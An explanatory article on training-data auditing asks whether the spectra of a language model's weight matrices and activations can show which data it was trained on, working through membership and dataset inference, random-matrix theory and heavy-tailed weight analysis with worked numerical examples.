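# Can Spectral Statistics of Internal Representations Reveal Which Data a Model Was Trained On?

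## What the test must show, and what a spectrum is

Training-data auditing tries to establish which data a machine-learning model was trained on by examining the finished model. Developers seldom publish their full training sets, so outsiders must look for evidence in the model itself. Most methods use the model's outputs, because a language model tends to predict text from its training set slightly better than comparable text from elsewhere. A smaller line of work uses the eigenvalues, singular values and leading directions of the matrices inside the model. The spectrum of a matrix is the full set of its eigenvalues or singular values.

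Suppose a publisher believes that a developer trained a language model on its archive of journal articles, and the developer denies it. An auditor with copies of the model's weights and the archive has to determine who is right. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) gives a similar example of a scholarly publisher that would want such a test.

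### Four claims

The publisher's complaint could mean any of four things, and good evidence for one may be poor evidence for another.

- The record claim: the developer trained the model on this particular article.
- The dataset claim: the developer trained the model on this archive, or on a good part of it.
- The kind claim: the developer trained the model on data like this, such as journal articles in the same fields.
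- The memorisation claim: the model retains a lot of detail about individual training records, whichever records those were.

Trying to decide a record claim is called membership inference. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, introduced its basic form to machine learning. An attacker who has one record and can query a model must decide whether the record was in the training set. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks that correctly identify a training record also tend to flag similar records the model never trained on. They imagine an auditor presenting such an attack to a judge, and the accused company responding with the attack's error rate on those similar records.

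Dataset inference tests whether a model was trained on a dataset by pooling weak signals from many records. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, argue that this suits copyright disputes better than testing single paragraphs, because authors complain about whole books. A positive result doesn't show which documents the developer used. Niu and colleagues therefore treat listing suspect documents as a separate problem, with its own limit on the expected share of false accusations in the list.

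*Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2021) studies the kind claim under the name "distribution inference". The attacker tries to learn a statistical property of the source of the training data, such as the proportion of women in a set of face photographs, rather than which photographs were used. Researchers can easily establish a kind claim when they mean to establish a narrower one, as Maini and colleagues showed with Pythia, a family of open language models whose training corpus is public. They compared Wikipedia passages that the developers had held back from training with Wikipedia text written after training had ended. A well-known membership test labelled the older passages as training data, scoring 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Pythia had trained on neither group, and the test had instead detected when the text was written. Our publisher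 could make the same mistake if the developer trained on a rival's journals.

The memorisation claim is about the model as a whole. Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, trained 44 networks on one image dataset and 44 on one table of numerical data, varying depth, width and training settings. They compared each network's stable rank, a rough count of the directions that matter in a weight matrix, with the overall success of a strong membership attack. The rank correlation was 0.87 for the images and 0.60 for the table. This could help a hospital decide whether a model is safe to release. It doesn't help the publisher, because the differences in stable rank came from architecture and settings, not from the training data, which was the same for every network in a group. Preen and Smith think stable rank was mainly a proxy for network size.

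A spectrum is a distribution-level statistic, a list of numbers that summarises a whole matrix and combines the effects of everything that shaped it. It therefore suits the memorisation and kind claims fairly well. It can bear on the dataset claim if the dataset is large or distinctive enough to shift the spectrum, and if the auditor knows what the spectrum would have been without it. It is unlikely to help with the record claim, because one ordinary article among many millions should barely change the spectrum, though an article that the developer repeated many times might change it noticeably.

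### Weights, activations and a worked example

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. The entries of the matrix are the weights, which are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. The layer's outputs are its activations, which change with the input. An auditor can therefore compute the spectrum of a weight matrix without any data, but a spectrum of activations depends on both the model and the set of inputs.

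A layer with two units might respond to four inputs with the activations (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each unit's activations average zero, so the variance of each unit is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5, and the covariance between them, the average of their product, is (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4. The covariance matrix holds these numbers in the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5).

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Multiplying (1, 1) by this matrix gives (9, 9), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 9. Multiplying (1, −1) gives (1, −1) back, so its eigenvalue is 1. Solving (5 − λ)² − 4² = 0 gives the same two eigenvalues without guessing the eigenvectors first. For a covariance matrix, each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its eigenvector. Nine tenths of the variation in this layer therefore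 lies along (1, 1), the direction in which the two units rise and fall together. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026) explains that in real layers with thousands of units, a few dominant eigenvalues mean that most of the variability lies in a low-dimensional subspace, while a flat spectrum means that it spreads over many directions.

Weight matrices are often not square, and then they have no eigenvalues. Singular values serve the same purpose and exist for any matrix W. They are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns swapped. For example, the matrix W with rows (0, 2) and (1, 0) turns an input (a, b) into (2b, a). It sends an input along the second coordinate to the first and doubles its length, and it sends an input along the first coordinate to the second with its length unchanged. The singular values are therefore 2 and 1. The input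 directions are called the right singular vectors, and the output directions are called the left singular vectors. The table of four activations above has singular values 6 and 2, and squaring these and dividing by the number of inputs gives the earlier eigenvalues, 9 and 1.

The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the leading directions, and they carry information that the eigenvalues lack. A covariance matrix with rows (5, −4) and (−4, 5) also has eigenvalues 9 and 1, but its leading direction is (1, −1), so one unit tends to rise when the other falls. Two layers can therefore have identical spectra and behave quite differently. If an archive leaves a trace that depends on its subject matter, we would look for it in the directions at least as much as in the eigenvalues.

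### Two ways of counting directions

Auditors often reduce a spectrum to one number, such as the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. For the singular values 4, 2, 1, 1, the stable rank is (16 + 4 + 1 + 1)/16 = 1.375, which is close to one because a single value dominates.

*The Effective Rank*, a 2007 signal-processing paper by Roy and Vetterli, defines the entropy effective rank. To compute it, we divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, which for the same list gives the shares 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. We then take the entropy of the shares, −Σ p ln p, which is 1.213, and raise e to that power, which gives 3.36. The entropy effective rank always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank (here 4), and equals the ordinary rank only when all the nonzero singular values are equal.

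So the same matrix has about one direction or more than three, depending on the formula. Gowda and Mittal (2026) report both measures in *Representations Have Trajectories* because the stable rank depends mainly on how dominant the top direction is, while the effective rank depends on how much is in the rest. Adding eight values of 0.5 to the list raises the stable rank only from 1.375 to 1.5, but it raises the effective rank from 3.36 to 8.49. The stable rank is never larger than the effective rank, as *ER-LoRA* (2025) notes.

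Formulas for "effective rank" also differ, so a reported value is hard to interpret without knowing which one produced it. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) takes the entropy over eigenvalues. Applied to the squares 16, 4, 1, 1, which are the eigenvalues of WᵀW, that version gives 2.28.

### When a statistic is evidence

Suppose the auditor finds a stable rank below 12 in some layer of the disputed model. This is evidence that the developer used the archive only if models trained with the archive are more likely to show such a value than models trained without it, all else equal. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two probabilities. If 60 in 100 models trained with the archive would show such a value, and 50 in 100 trained without it would, the ratio is 1.2 and the evidence is weak. If the figures are 60 and 1, the ratio is 60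 and the evidence is much stronger. A striking value is not evidence by itself, since even a matrix of pure noise has a largest singular value.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) based their attack in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* on this ratio. It compares how probable the whole model is if a record was used in training with how probable it is if the record was left out. Nobody can compute those probabilities, so they replaced the whole model with a single number, its loss (prediction error) on the record. They then trained many "shadow models" with and without the record to estimate the distribution of the loss in each case. A spectral statistic could replace the loss without changing the logic of the test.

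*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) gives "everything else equal" a precise meaning. In its hypothetical setup, the developer collects the disputed data along with everything else, flips a coin to decide whether to remove it, and then trains the model. The null hypothesis is that the data was removed. The false positive rate is the probability, over repeated trainings under that hypothesis, that the test indicates the model was trained on the data. The true positive rate is the probability of the same result when the data was kept.

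Testing other data on the same model does not measure this false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a record on which half of all models trained without it would, by luck, have zero loss. A test that treats low loss as proof of training would be wrong about that record for half of those models, even if it made no mistakes on other untrained records. They argue that outsiders cannot repeatedly retrain large commercial models to measure the rate, because the training set and procedure are secret and the cost is prohibitive.

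Researchers commonly summarise a test by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots true positives against false positives as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But AUC can mislead, because an attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses on the rest, an example from Carlini and colleagues, has an AUC barely above 0.5. Against an image classifier, a simple loss threshold was right 60% of the time overall but caught no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. An accusation needs a low false positive rate, so the relevant measure is the true positive rate at a low false positive rate.

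### The matched control model

The ideal comparison is with a control model trained in the same way but without the disputed dataset. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came very close to this. They repeated a late, 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A known seed fixes the order of the training data, so they could use the same data in the same order, except at 0.197% of positions, where they inserted their own documents. These came from 7,814 pairs matched for domain and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document of each pair to insert. The institute's original run served as the control.

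The test compared how probable each document was under the two models. For documents that appeared once in the training data, the AUC was 0.767, but at a false positive rate of 1% the test identified only 3.8% of them. If one document in a hundred had been in the training data, about 96% of the documents flagged at that threshold would not have been. The test did far better on collections of documents, where 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training four times in five at a 5% false positive rate. It needed 14 pairs when the control was trained on the data in a different order, and 87 when the only control was the published checkpoint from before the training stage.

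Training on the inserted scientific preprints also raised the log-likelihood of preprints that neither model had trained on, by 0.042 per token. Preprints in the training set gained a further 0.023 per token. So even with an excellent control, an auditor may only be able to show that the model trained on this kind of data. To show that it trained on a particular dataset, the auditor also needs a held-out set of data from the same source that the model certainly did not train on, such as articles the publisher had accepted but not yet released.

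These measurements used probabilities, but a spectrum needs the same comparison. A single control gives only one value of the statistic without the archive, so several are needed to show how much it varies between runs. This is practical at small scale. For example, the experiments in *idSCD* (2026), a method for attributing datasets from a model's internals, include models trained on mixtures that each leave out one dataset. Even so, *idSCD* recommends treating its results as statistical evidence, not definitive proof.

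### What the auditor can get hold of

Which of these comparisons are possible depends on access.

| The auditor has | This makes possible |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Tests on generated text, or on token probabilities where the developer exposes them; no internal spectrum |
| Activations | Covariance spectra for the disputed dataset and for a held-out set |
| Final weights | Singular values and vectors of every weight matrix, and activations for any input |
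| The base model as well | The weight update ΔW: the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before |
| Checkpoints | The spectrum at successive points in training |
| Training logs | The settings, and sometimes the data order, needed to build a matched control |

Papers use the usual labels for these levels inconsistently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) counts activations as grey-box access and weights as white-box, and puts training data and documentation in a separate category, "outside-the-box". Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of privacy attacks, classify knowledge of the public base model as grey-box. Niu and colleagues count token probabilities as black-box access, while Maini and colleagues count them as grey-box. Some services withhold even token probabilities, and *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in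 Large Language Models* (2025) addresses that case.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically excludes the training data. An auditor who had a complete and trustworthy copy of that data could search it for the archive. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) describe investigators with partial access, who have weights but no training data, or logs but no system prompts. An auditor with only the final weights can compute every spectrum described here but has no matched model for comparison.

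## How training data shapes a spectrum, and what a random matrix would show

An auditor who has a model's final weights but no matched control model can still compare the spectrum of each weight matrix with what a random matrix would have. Training usually starts from random weights, and mathematicians can predict the spectrum of a large random matrix very accurately, so a clear departure from that prediction suggests that training changed the matrix. Whether it also suggests anything about a particular archive depends on how training data changes the weights.

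### How examples add up in a layer

Most networks learn by gradient descent. The developer runs some examples through the model, measures the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. In a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, the gradient for one example (how fast the loss changes with each weight) is the outer product exᵀ. The error signal e lists how fast the loss would change if each of the layer's outputs rose. The entry of exᵀ in row i and column j is the i-th number in e times the j-th number in x. In a language model, x is the list of activations entering the layer at one token (a word or part of a word), so a document of 1,000 tokens contributes 1,000 of these products.

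The gradient for a batch is the sum of its outer products. Under plain gradient descent, the total change in W is minus the sum of all the batch gradients, each multiplied by the learning rate. An outer product has only one nonzero singular value, the length of e times the length of x, and the corresponding singular vectors point along e and x.

Suppose 100 examples each contribute an outer product of size 1. Ninety have the same input and error directions, and the other ten have directions at right angles to those and to each other. The sum has one singular value of 90 and ten of 1. A direction that many examples share becomes a leading one, while a rare direction stays in the tail of the spectrum among many others of similar size.

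Real training is less tidy, partly because examples can cancel. If 45 of the ninety had the opposite error signal, all ninety would sum to zero and leave no trace in the weights. Error signals also shrink as the model learns, so once it predicts a kind of text well, more of the same text barely changes the weights. If the publisher's articles closely resemble others in the training set, the archive may leave little trace of its own, however many articles it contains.

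### A case with an exact solution

In an ordinary network, the error signals depend on all the other weights and change after every step, so nobody can write a formula for the final sum. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, made the problem solvable by leaving out the nonlinear functions between layers. This gives a deep linear network, in which two layers multiply the input by W₁ and then by W₂.

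When such a network learns to turn inputs x into targets y by reducing the squared error, the learning equations depend on the data only through two sums over examples, Σxxᵀ and Σyxᵀ. If the developer has rescaled the inputs so that Σxxᵀ is the identity matrix, everything the network can learn from the dataset is in Σyxᵀ, the input-output correlation matrix. The singular value decomposition of this matrix splits it into modes, each of which pairs an input pattern with an output pattern. A mode's singular value s measures how strongly its two patterns are correlated in the data.

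From a suitable small starting point, the network learns each mode separately. If a mode has strength s and the network has learned an amount u of it, then du/dt = 2u(s − u)/τ, where τ is the reciprocal of the learning rate. u follows an S-shaped curve from near zero to s, taking a time roughly proportional to 1/s. With τ = 1 and a starting value of 0.001, a mode of strength 10 is half learned at time 0.46, a mode of strength 1 at time 3.5, and a mode of strength 0.1 at time 23. If training stopped at time 5, the network would have learned nearly all of the first two modes and about 3% of the third. The final spectrum therefore depends on how long training lasted as well as on the data.

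Saxe and colleagues checked the curves on an artificial dataset of 32 items, each with 1,000 features generated along the branches of a tree. A nonlinear network followed roughly the same curves, though they thought the match probably depended on the problem.

The exact solution also limits what anyone could recover, because it depends on the training data only through sums over examples. If we replace two training records, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, the cross terms cancel and both Σxxᵀ and Σyxᵀ stay exactly the same. A linear network starting from the same weights would follow the same training path to the same final weights, although the new dataset contains neither original record. No test on those weights could show which dataset the developer used. Nonlinear networks lack this exact symmetry and can retain more about individual records.

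### The spectrum of pure noise

Suppose an auditor records 4,096 samples of 1,024 independent noise variables, each with variance 1. Every direction has the same true variance, so every eigenvalue of the true covariance matrix is 1. The eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix will be unequal, because with so many directions, some will vary more than others in the sample by chance.

The Marchenko–Pastur law describes how far the eigenvalues spread. Let γ be the number of dimensions divided by the number of samples, and σ² the variance of each entry. As both numbers grow, with γ held fixed, the eigenvalues fill the range between two edges:

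λ₋ = σ²(1 − √γ)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + √γ)²

Between the edges, the eigenvalue density at λ is √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πσ²γλ). In the example, γ is 1/4, so the edges are 0.25 and 2.25. The largest eigenvalue is about nine times the smallest, even though the data has no structure. With a million samples, the edges would be about 0.94 and 1.07.

The same law applies to a weight matrix W with N rows and M columns, where M is the smaller number. Here γ is M/N, and the eigenvalues are those of WᵀW divided by N. Martin and Mahoney (2018) used the law this way in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*. In a finite matrix, the largest eigenvalue varies around the edge, by at most about 0.02 in the layers they studied. A more serious problem is that the auditor doesn't know σ² in advance and has to estimate it from the same matrix, where any real spikes inflate the estimate. In their example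 of one layer of a small image classifier, one fit sets aside nine large eigenvalues and another sets aside eighteen, so the number of spikes is partly a matter of judgement. As a check, they suggest shuffling the entries of the matrix at random, which removes the structure but keeps the entries. The spectrum of the shuffled matrix shows where the noise edge lies for a matrix of that size.

### How strong a pattern must be to show

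Suppose that one direction really does have a larger variance, ℓ, while all the others have variance 1. One might expect a slightly larger eigenvalue to appear whenever ℓ is above 1, but it doesn't. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, found a sharp threshold, which now carries their names. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, proved a version for a much wider class of data:

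- If ℓ is at most 1 + √γ, the largest eigenvalue in the sample settles at the noise edge, exactly as if the pattern were absent.
- If ℓ is above 1 + √γ, one eigenvalue leaves the bulk and settles at ℓ(1 + γ/(ℓ − 1)).

With 1,024 dimensions and 4,096 samples, the threshold is 1.5. A direction with variance 1.4 produces no spike in the eigenvalues. One with variance 2 produces a spike at 2.5, just beyond the edge at 2.25, and one with variance 3 produces a spike at 3.375. The formula is accurate even at modest sizes. Baik and Silverstein simulated 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 samples with two true variances of 3 and 4, for which the formula predicts spikes at 3.75 and 4.67. They observed spikes at 3.78 and 4.59, and at 3.76 and 4.67 when the data consisted only of plus and minus ones.

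We can use the threshold to ask how large or how unusual a group of documents must be before it shows. Suppose that the noise variables are a layer's activations, and that a share ε of them come from one group. The group's activations are like all the others except that their mean is δ standard deviations away along some direction. The variance along that direction is then the ordinary variance of 1 plus the variance between the two means:

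ℓ = 1 + ε(1 − ε)δ²

The group produces a spike only if ε(1 − ε)δ² is greater than √γ. For 1,024 dimensions, this gives the smallest shift that shows.

| Group's share of the data | Shift needed with 4,096 activations | Shift needed with 1,000,000 activations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 7.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.1% | 22 | 5.7 |
| One in a million | 707 | 179 |

An archive that makes up 1% of the data might plausibly differ from the rest by 1.8 standard deviations in some direction, so an auditor with enough activations could hope to detect it. One record in a million would be much harder to detect, because it would have to be shifted by more than five times the length of a typical activation vector, which in this example is 32 standard deviations (the square root of 1,024). The figure of 707 for 4,096 activations means little, since the sample would probably not include the record at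 all. The required shift falls only with the fourth root of the number of activations, so halving it takes sixteen times as many.

These figures are for an easy case. Real activations already vary much more in some directions than in others, so an auditor would have to distinguish the group's spike from that existing variation. The calculation also applies to a group within the inputs the auditor runs through the model, which may not be the inputs the developer trained on. Finding planted examples in a training set depends on a similar trade-off between a group's size and its distance from the rest.

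### One gradient step

*High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) analyzes how one training step changes a random weight matrix. The network has two layers, both random, and only the first is updated. Before the update, the network's predictions are close to zero, so the error on each example is almost entirely its label. The error signals therefore all point along nearly the same direction, set by the second layer's weights, and the sum of outer products is close to a single outer product. Its input side is the sum of the training inputs, each weighted by its label.

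The updated matrix is the old random one plus this nearly rank-one change. Ba and colleagues proved that the bulk of the spectrum still follows the Marchenko–Pastur law, and that a spike appears only if the strength of the change, θ, exceeds ψ^(1/4), where ψ is the number of hidden units per input dimension. The largest singular value then settles at √((1 + θ²)(ψ + θ²))/θ. Squaring this and writing ℓ for 1 + θ² and γ for ψ gives Baik and Silverstein's earlier formula for the spike's location.

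The strength θ is proportional to the learning rate. With as many hidden units as input dimensions, the noise edge for singular values is 2 and the threshold for θ is 1. A step with θ = 2 produces a spike at 2.5. If the developer had used the same data with 40% of that learning rate, θ would be 0.8 and there would be no spike. The corresponding singular vector would not help either, because its overlap with the pattern in the data tends to zero below the threshold. Finding no spike is therefore weak evidence that the developer did not use the data.

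When a spike appears, its direction has two parts. One reflects the real relationship between inputs and labels, which any sample from the same source would share. The other comes from chance features of the particular training sample. For a purely linear relationship without label noise, the chance part makes up a share 1/(1 + r) of the update's squared length on the input side, where r is the number of training examples per input dimension. With four examples per dimension the share is a fifth, and with a thousand it is about 0.1%. Only the chance part could distinguish the publisher's archive from a rival's archive in the same fields, and it shrinks as the dataset grows. The result covers one training step in a small idealised network, so the percentages don't carry over to a language model, but there too the shared part would support only a claim about the kind of data used.

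### Heavy tails and the six phases

Martin and Mahoney examined the weight matrices of many published models and found that a random bulk with a few spikes described small, old networks better than large ones. LeNet5, an early network for reading handwritten digits, had this kind of spectrum. In AlexNet, the image classifier that set off much of the interest in deep learning in 2012, and in nearly every other large model they examined, the eigenvalues had no clear noise edge and trailed off gradually over a wide range.

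They described the trail as a power law, in which the density of eigenvalues at λ is proportional to λ^(−α). When α is 2, doubling λ cuts the density to a quarter, and when α is 6 it cuts it to a sixty-fourth, so a small exponent means a heavy tail. They called this heavy-tailed self-regularisation. Regularisation is anything that keeps a model from fitting chance patterns in its training set, and here it seemed to arise from training itself. They sorted the spectra they had seen into five phases and added a sixth for a kind of failure.

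| Phase | Spectrum of the weight matrix |
|---|---|
| Random-like | Fits the Marchenko–Pastur law |
| Bleeding-out | A few eigenvalues gather at or just beyond the noise edge |
| Bulk plus spikes | A noise bulk, with some eigenvalues far beyond the edge |
| Bulk-decay | The edge blurs and a heavy tail begins to form |
| Heavy-tailed | No usable noise edge; the tail resembles a power law |
| Rank-collapse | Many eigenvalues at zero, from excessive regularisation |

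In their most important experiment for our purposes, they trained a reduced version of AlexNet repeatedly on the same images and changed only the batch size, the number of examples in each gradient step. As they lowered it from 500 to 2, the spectra moved continuously from random-like to heavy-tailed. Because the dataset stayed the same, an auditor who inferred the training data from the phase would have been misled.

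Most later work concerns whether the tail predicts model quality. *SETOL* (2025), a theory that develops the original programme, holds that between 2 and 6, smaller exponents tend to go with better models, and it treats 2 as a critical value. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) connects heavy tails to the strong correlations that training creates among the weights. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, offer the most developed support so far. They derived a score from a standard Bayesian measure of model quality, and it needs only the spectrum of the final layer. When its one free setting is at the best value, the score compares the arithmetic and geometric means of the eigenvalues. It tracked test accuracy well across published image classifiers and the Pythia and Qwen3.5 families of language models.

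The full formula in the derivation also contains terms that depend on the training targets. Wilson and colleagues drop these terms because they cancel when one compares models trained on the same dataset. This omission matters to an auditor because the dropped terms are the part of the formula that could have distinguished one dataset from another.

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, agreed that only the largest singular values and their vectors depart from random-matrix predictions, but found that the tail generally does not follow a power law. Martin and Mahoney had also warned that their method of estimating the exponent α is reliable only for values between about 1.5 and 3.5, which cover less than half of the range now associated with good models.

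Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist made a broader criticism in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (November 2026). They trained 100 small networks to read handwritten digits. The networks reached 96.8% accuracy, and each layer's average exponent was between 2 and 6, in line with the theory. The researchers then reset one layer at a time to its weights from before training. Resetting the third, fourth or fifth of the six layers lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, yet the exponents scattered far outside that range. Some networks ruined by randomising a layer still had a "good" exponent of around 5. The researchers also found no useful relation between exponent and performance when they randomised layers in GPT-2. Among 10,000 untrained layers, a small number had exponents in the good range by chance.

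The two 2026 results are compatible, because a statistic can track quality among models trained in the usual ways and still fail when someone alters a layer by hand. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that trained models fall in the good range partly because developers initialise them in similar ways. Architecture also affects the statistic. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026), replacing a language model's normalisation step, which rescales activations, with a simpler bounding function raised the share of layers in the power-law range from 63.6% to 92.2%, but the loss on held-out text was 27.9% worse.

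Neither side of this dispute claims that the exponent identifies a dataset, and the stronger form of the theory implies that it cannot. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) summarises that form as the claim that well-trained layers reach an exponent of 2 "irrespective of training data, model architecture and training procedure". If that were exactly true, the exponent would be the same whether or not the training data included the archive. If the claim is false, the exponent does vary, but in the experiments above it varied with batch size, initialisation and architecture while the data stayed the same.

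### What a non-random spectrum is evidence of

Suppose the auditor tests a layer of the disputed model against the Marchenko–Pastur law and finds a very poor fit, with dozens of spikes. This is good evidence that the model learned something, but not that it learned from the archive, because a model trained on everything except the archive would fail the same test. Since the result is almost equally likely either way, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the result barely strengthens the publisher's case. A smaller p-value doesn't help, because it is only stronger evidence that the weights aren't noise, which nobody in the dispute doubts. A fine-tuning update needs its own noise baseline, but a poor fit to that baseline also shows only that the update isn't noise.

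Training can leave non-random structure in a network's weights even when the labels are random. *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022) compared networks trained with correct labels, with 40% of the labels randomised, and with all of them randomised. The small singular values of the weight matrices followed the Marchenko–Pastur law, but the singular vectors for the large ones deviated from randomness more than chance would explain. This deviation was only somewhat weaker when all the labels were random.

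Departures from the law in activations also have many possible causes. Ettori uses them, along with other spectral features, to detect when a language model is making things up or has received an unfamiliar kind of input. An auditor who saw such a departure would therefore have several explanations to consider besides training on the archive.

A good fit to the law does little to show that a matrix contains no learned structure. Martin and Mahoney point out that a matrix can fit the law well even when the network performs far better than chance. The learned structure is then too weak to show in the eigenvalues, as we would expect if it falls below the spike threshold.

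### Different functions with the same spectrum

Any rotation preserves the spectrum, as in the earlier pair of covariance matrices with eigenvalues 9 and 1. Let R be a rotation, so that RᵀR is the identity. If we replace W with RW, then (RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW, so the singular values stay the same even though the layer's outputs point in different directions. Rotating the inputs instead, by replacing W with WR, also preserves the singular values.

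The earlier matrix, which turns (a, b) into (2b, a), has singular values 2 and 1, and so does the matrix that turns (a, b) into (2a, b). If a measured how much a text was about physics and b how much it was about law, a layer with the first matrix would amplify law and a layer with the second would amplify physics. That difference would matter to a publisher of law journals, but the spectrum does not show it. The spectrum leaves out a larger share of the information in larger matrices. Specifying a square matrix with 1,000 rows takes a million numbers, of which the singular values supply 1,000 and the singular vectors supply the other 999,000.

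An experiment by Mason-Williams and colleagues shows this, though they designed it to test the exponent. They chose the singular values of every layer before training and held them fixed while the network learned the singular vectors. The networks still learned to read digits with about 90% accuracy, whether the exponents were between 2 and 6, between 10 and 12, or between 18 and 20. Accuracy was lower than with ordinary training, which they attributed to the constraint. Because the spectra were fixed beforehand, they could contain no information about the training data, and everything the networks learned from the images was in the singular vectors and other trainable parameters.

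Two networks can also compute the same function with different spectra. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If we multiply the weights going into a ReLU layer by 10 and divide the weights coming out of it by 10, the outputs don't change, but the eigenvalues of WᵀW for the first matrix become 100 times larger. The stable rank and the exponent α stay the same because they depend on ratios. The raw singular values change, so an auditor should not compare them between two models without first putting them on a common scale.

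Directions are harder to compare between models than eigenvalues. Renumbering a network's hidden units does not change its behaviour or spectrum, but it rearranges the entries of the singular vectors on the hidden side. The units of two separately trained networks are almost never in the same order. The vectors on the input side of the first layer avoid this problem because both models receive the same input features in the same order. In deeper layers, the auditor must either match the units first or run the same texts through both models and compare the responses.

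## Reading the weights of a finished model

An auditor who has only the final weights of a disputed model can compare its spectra with those of reference models whose training data is public. The auditor computes the singular values of every weight matrix and reduces each set to one number, such as the stable rank or the exponent α. For a language model with 32 layers and seven matrices in each, this gives a list of 224 numbers. The auditor then looks for the reference model with the most similar list, or trains a classifier on the lists of many reference models.

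The reference models stand in for the matched control model, but they usually differ from the disputed model in much more than training data. The result therefore depends heavily on which models the auditor can find and what else those models have in common.

### Naming a small network's training set

The idea worked early on for small networks. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained about 16,000 small image classifiers, each on one of five public datasets: handwritten digits, house numbers, clothing, and two collections of photographs of animals and vehicles. They chose each network's learning rate, batch size, optimiser, activation function and type of starting weights at random. They then trained a second network, a meta-classifier, to predict the dataset from a finished network's weights, and it did so with fairly high accuracy.

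A much simpler classifier did nearly as well using 480 summary statistics, such as the mean, variance and percentiles of the weights in each layer, and no singular values. The most useful statistics for identifying the dataset measured how sharply neighbouring weights differ in the first layer's filters. Those filters detect edges, so their weights reflect the edges typical of the training images.

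Eilertsen and colleagues used the same architecture, with 92,868 weights, for every network in this test, and the same size for every image. They trained each network on one complete dataset, which was always among the five candidates. The result supports a claim about the kind of data a network was trained on, because house numbers and clothing are very different kinds of image. The test did not cover networks trained on different halves of one dataset, or on a mixture that might include a disputed collection. Even with such different datasets, the starting weights, activation function and optimiser were generally easier to recognise than the data.

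*MLDS* (2021) tested a longer list of candidate training sets. With five candidates and 1,000 example networks for each, the best classifier identified the right training set 99% to 100% of the time. With 100 candidates, it was right 46% of the time, compared with the 1% expected from guessing. But this required 100,000 example networks, and nobody could train that many large language models.

### How far the data moves the spectrum

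These classifiers could use anything in the weights. A spectral test can use only what the data does to the spectrum, and Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Shadows*, measured this in a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it four times from scratch on about 1.2 trillion tokens:

- The baseline used a varied, deduplicated dataset, and the learning rate fell steadily during training.
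- A control run used the same data but kept the learning rate high.
- A repetition run changed the first half of training. The researchers kept a random tenth of the samples, repeated each one ten times and dropped the rest.
- A rewriting run also changed the first half. Another language model rewrote the samples in commoner words and more uniform formats.

They then counted the weight matrices whose exponent α was between 2 and 6, the range that heavy-tailed theory associates with good models.

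| Run | Share of matrices in the range at the end | Difference from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.6% | |
| Same data, high learning rate | 61.2% | −17.4 points |
| Repeated data | 81.3% | +2.7 points |
| Rewritten data | 77.2% | −1.4 points |

Changing the learning rate moved the statistic more than six times as far as either change to the data. These shares fit a count out of 224 matrices, so repeating the data moved six matrices into the range and rewriting it moved three out. The baseline's share fell by about seven matrices between step 20,000 and the final step, 72,000. An auditor who saw a share of 77% could not tell whether the developer had rewritten half the data or stopped training at a different point.

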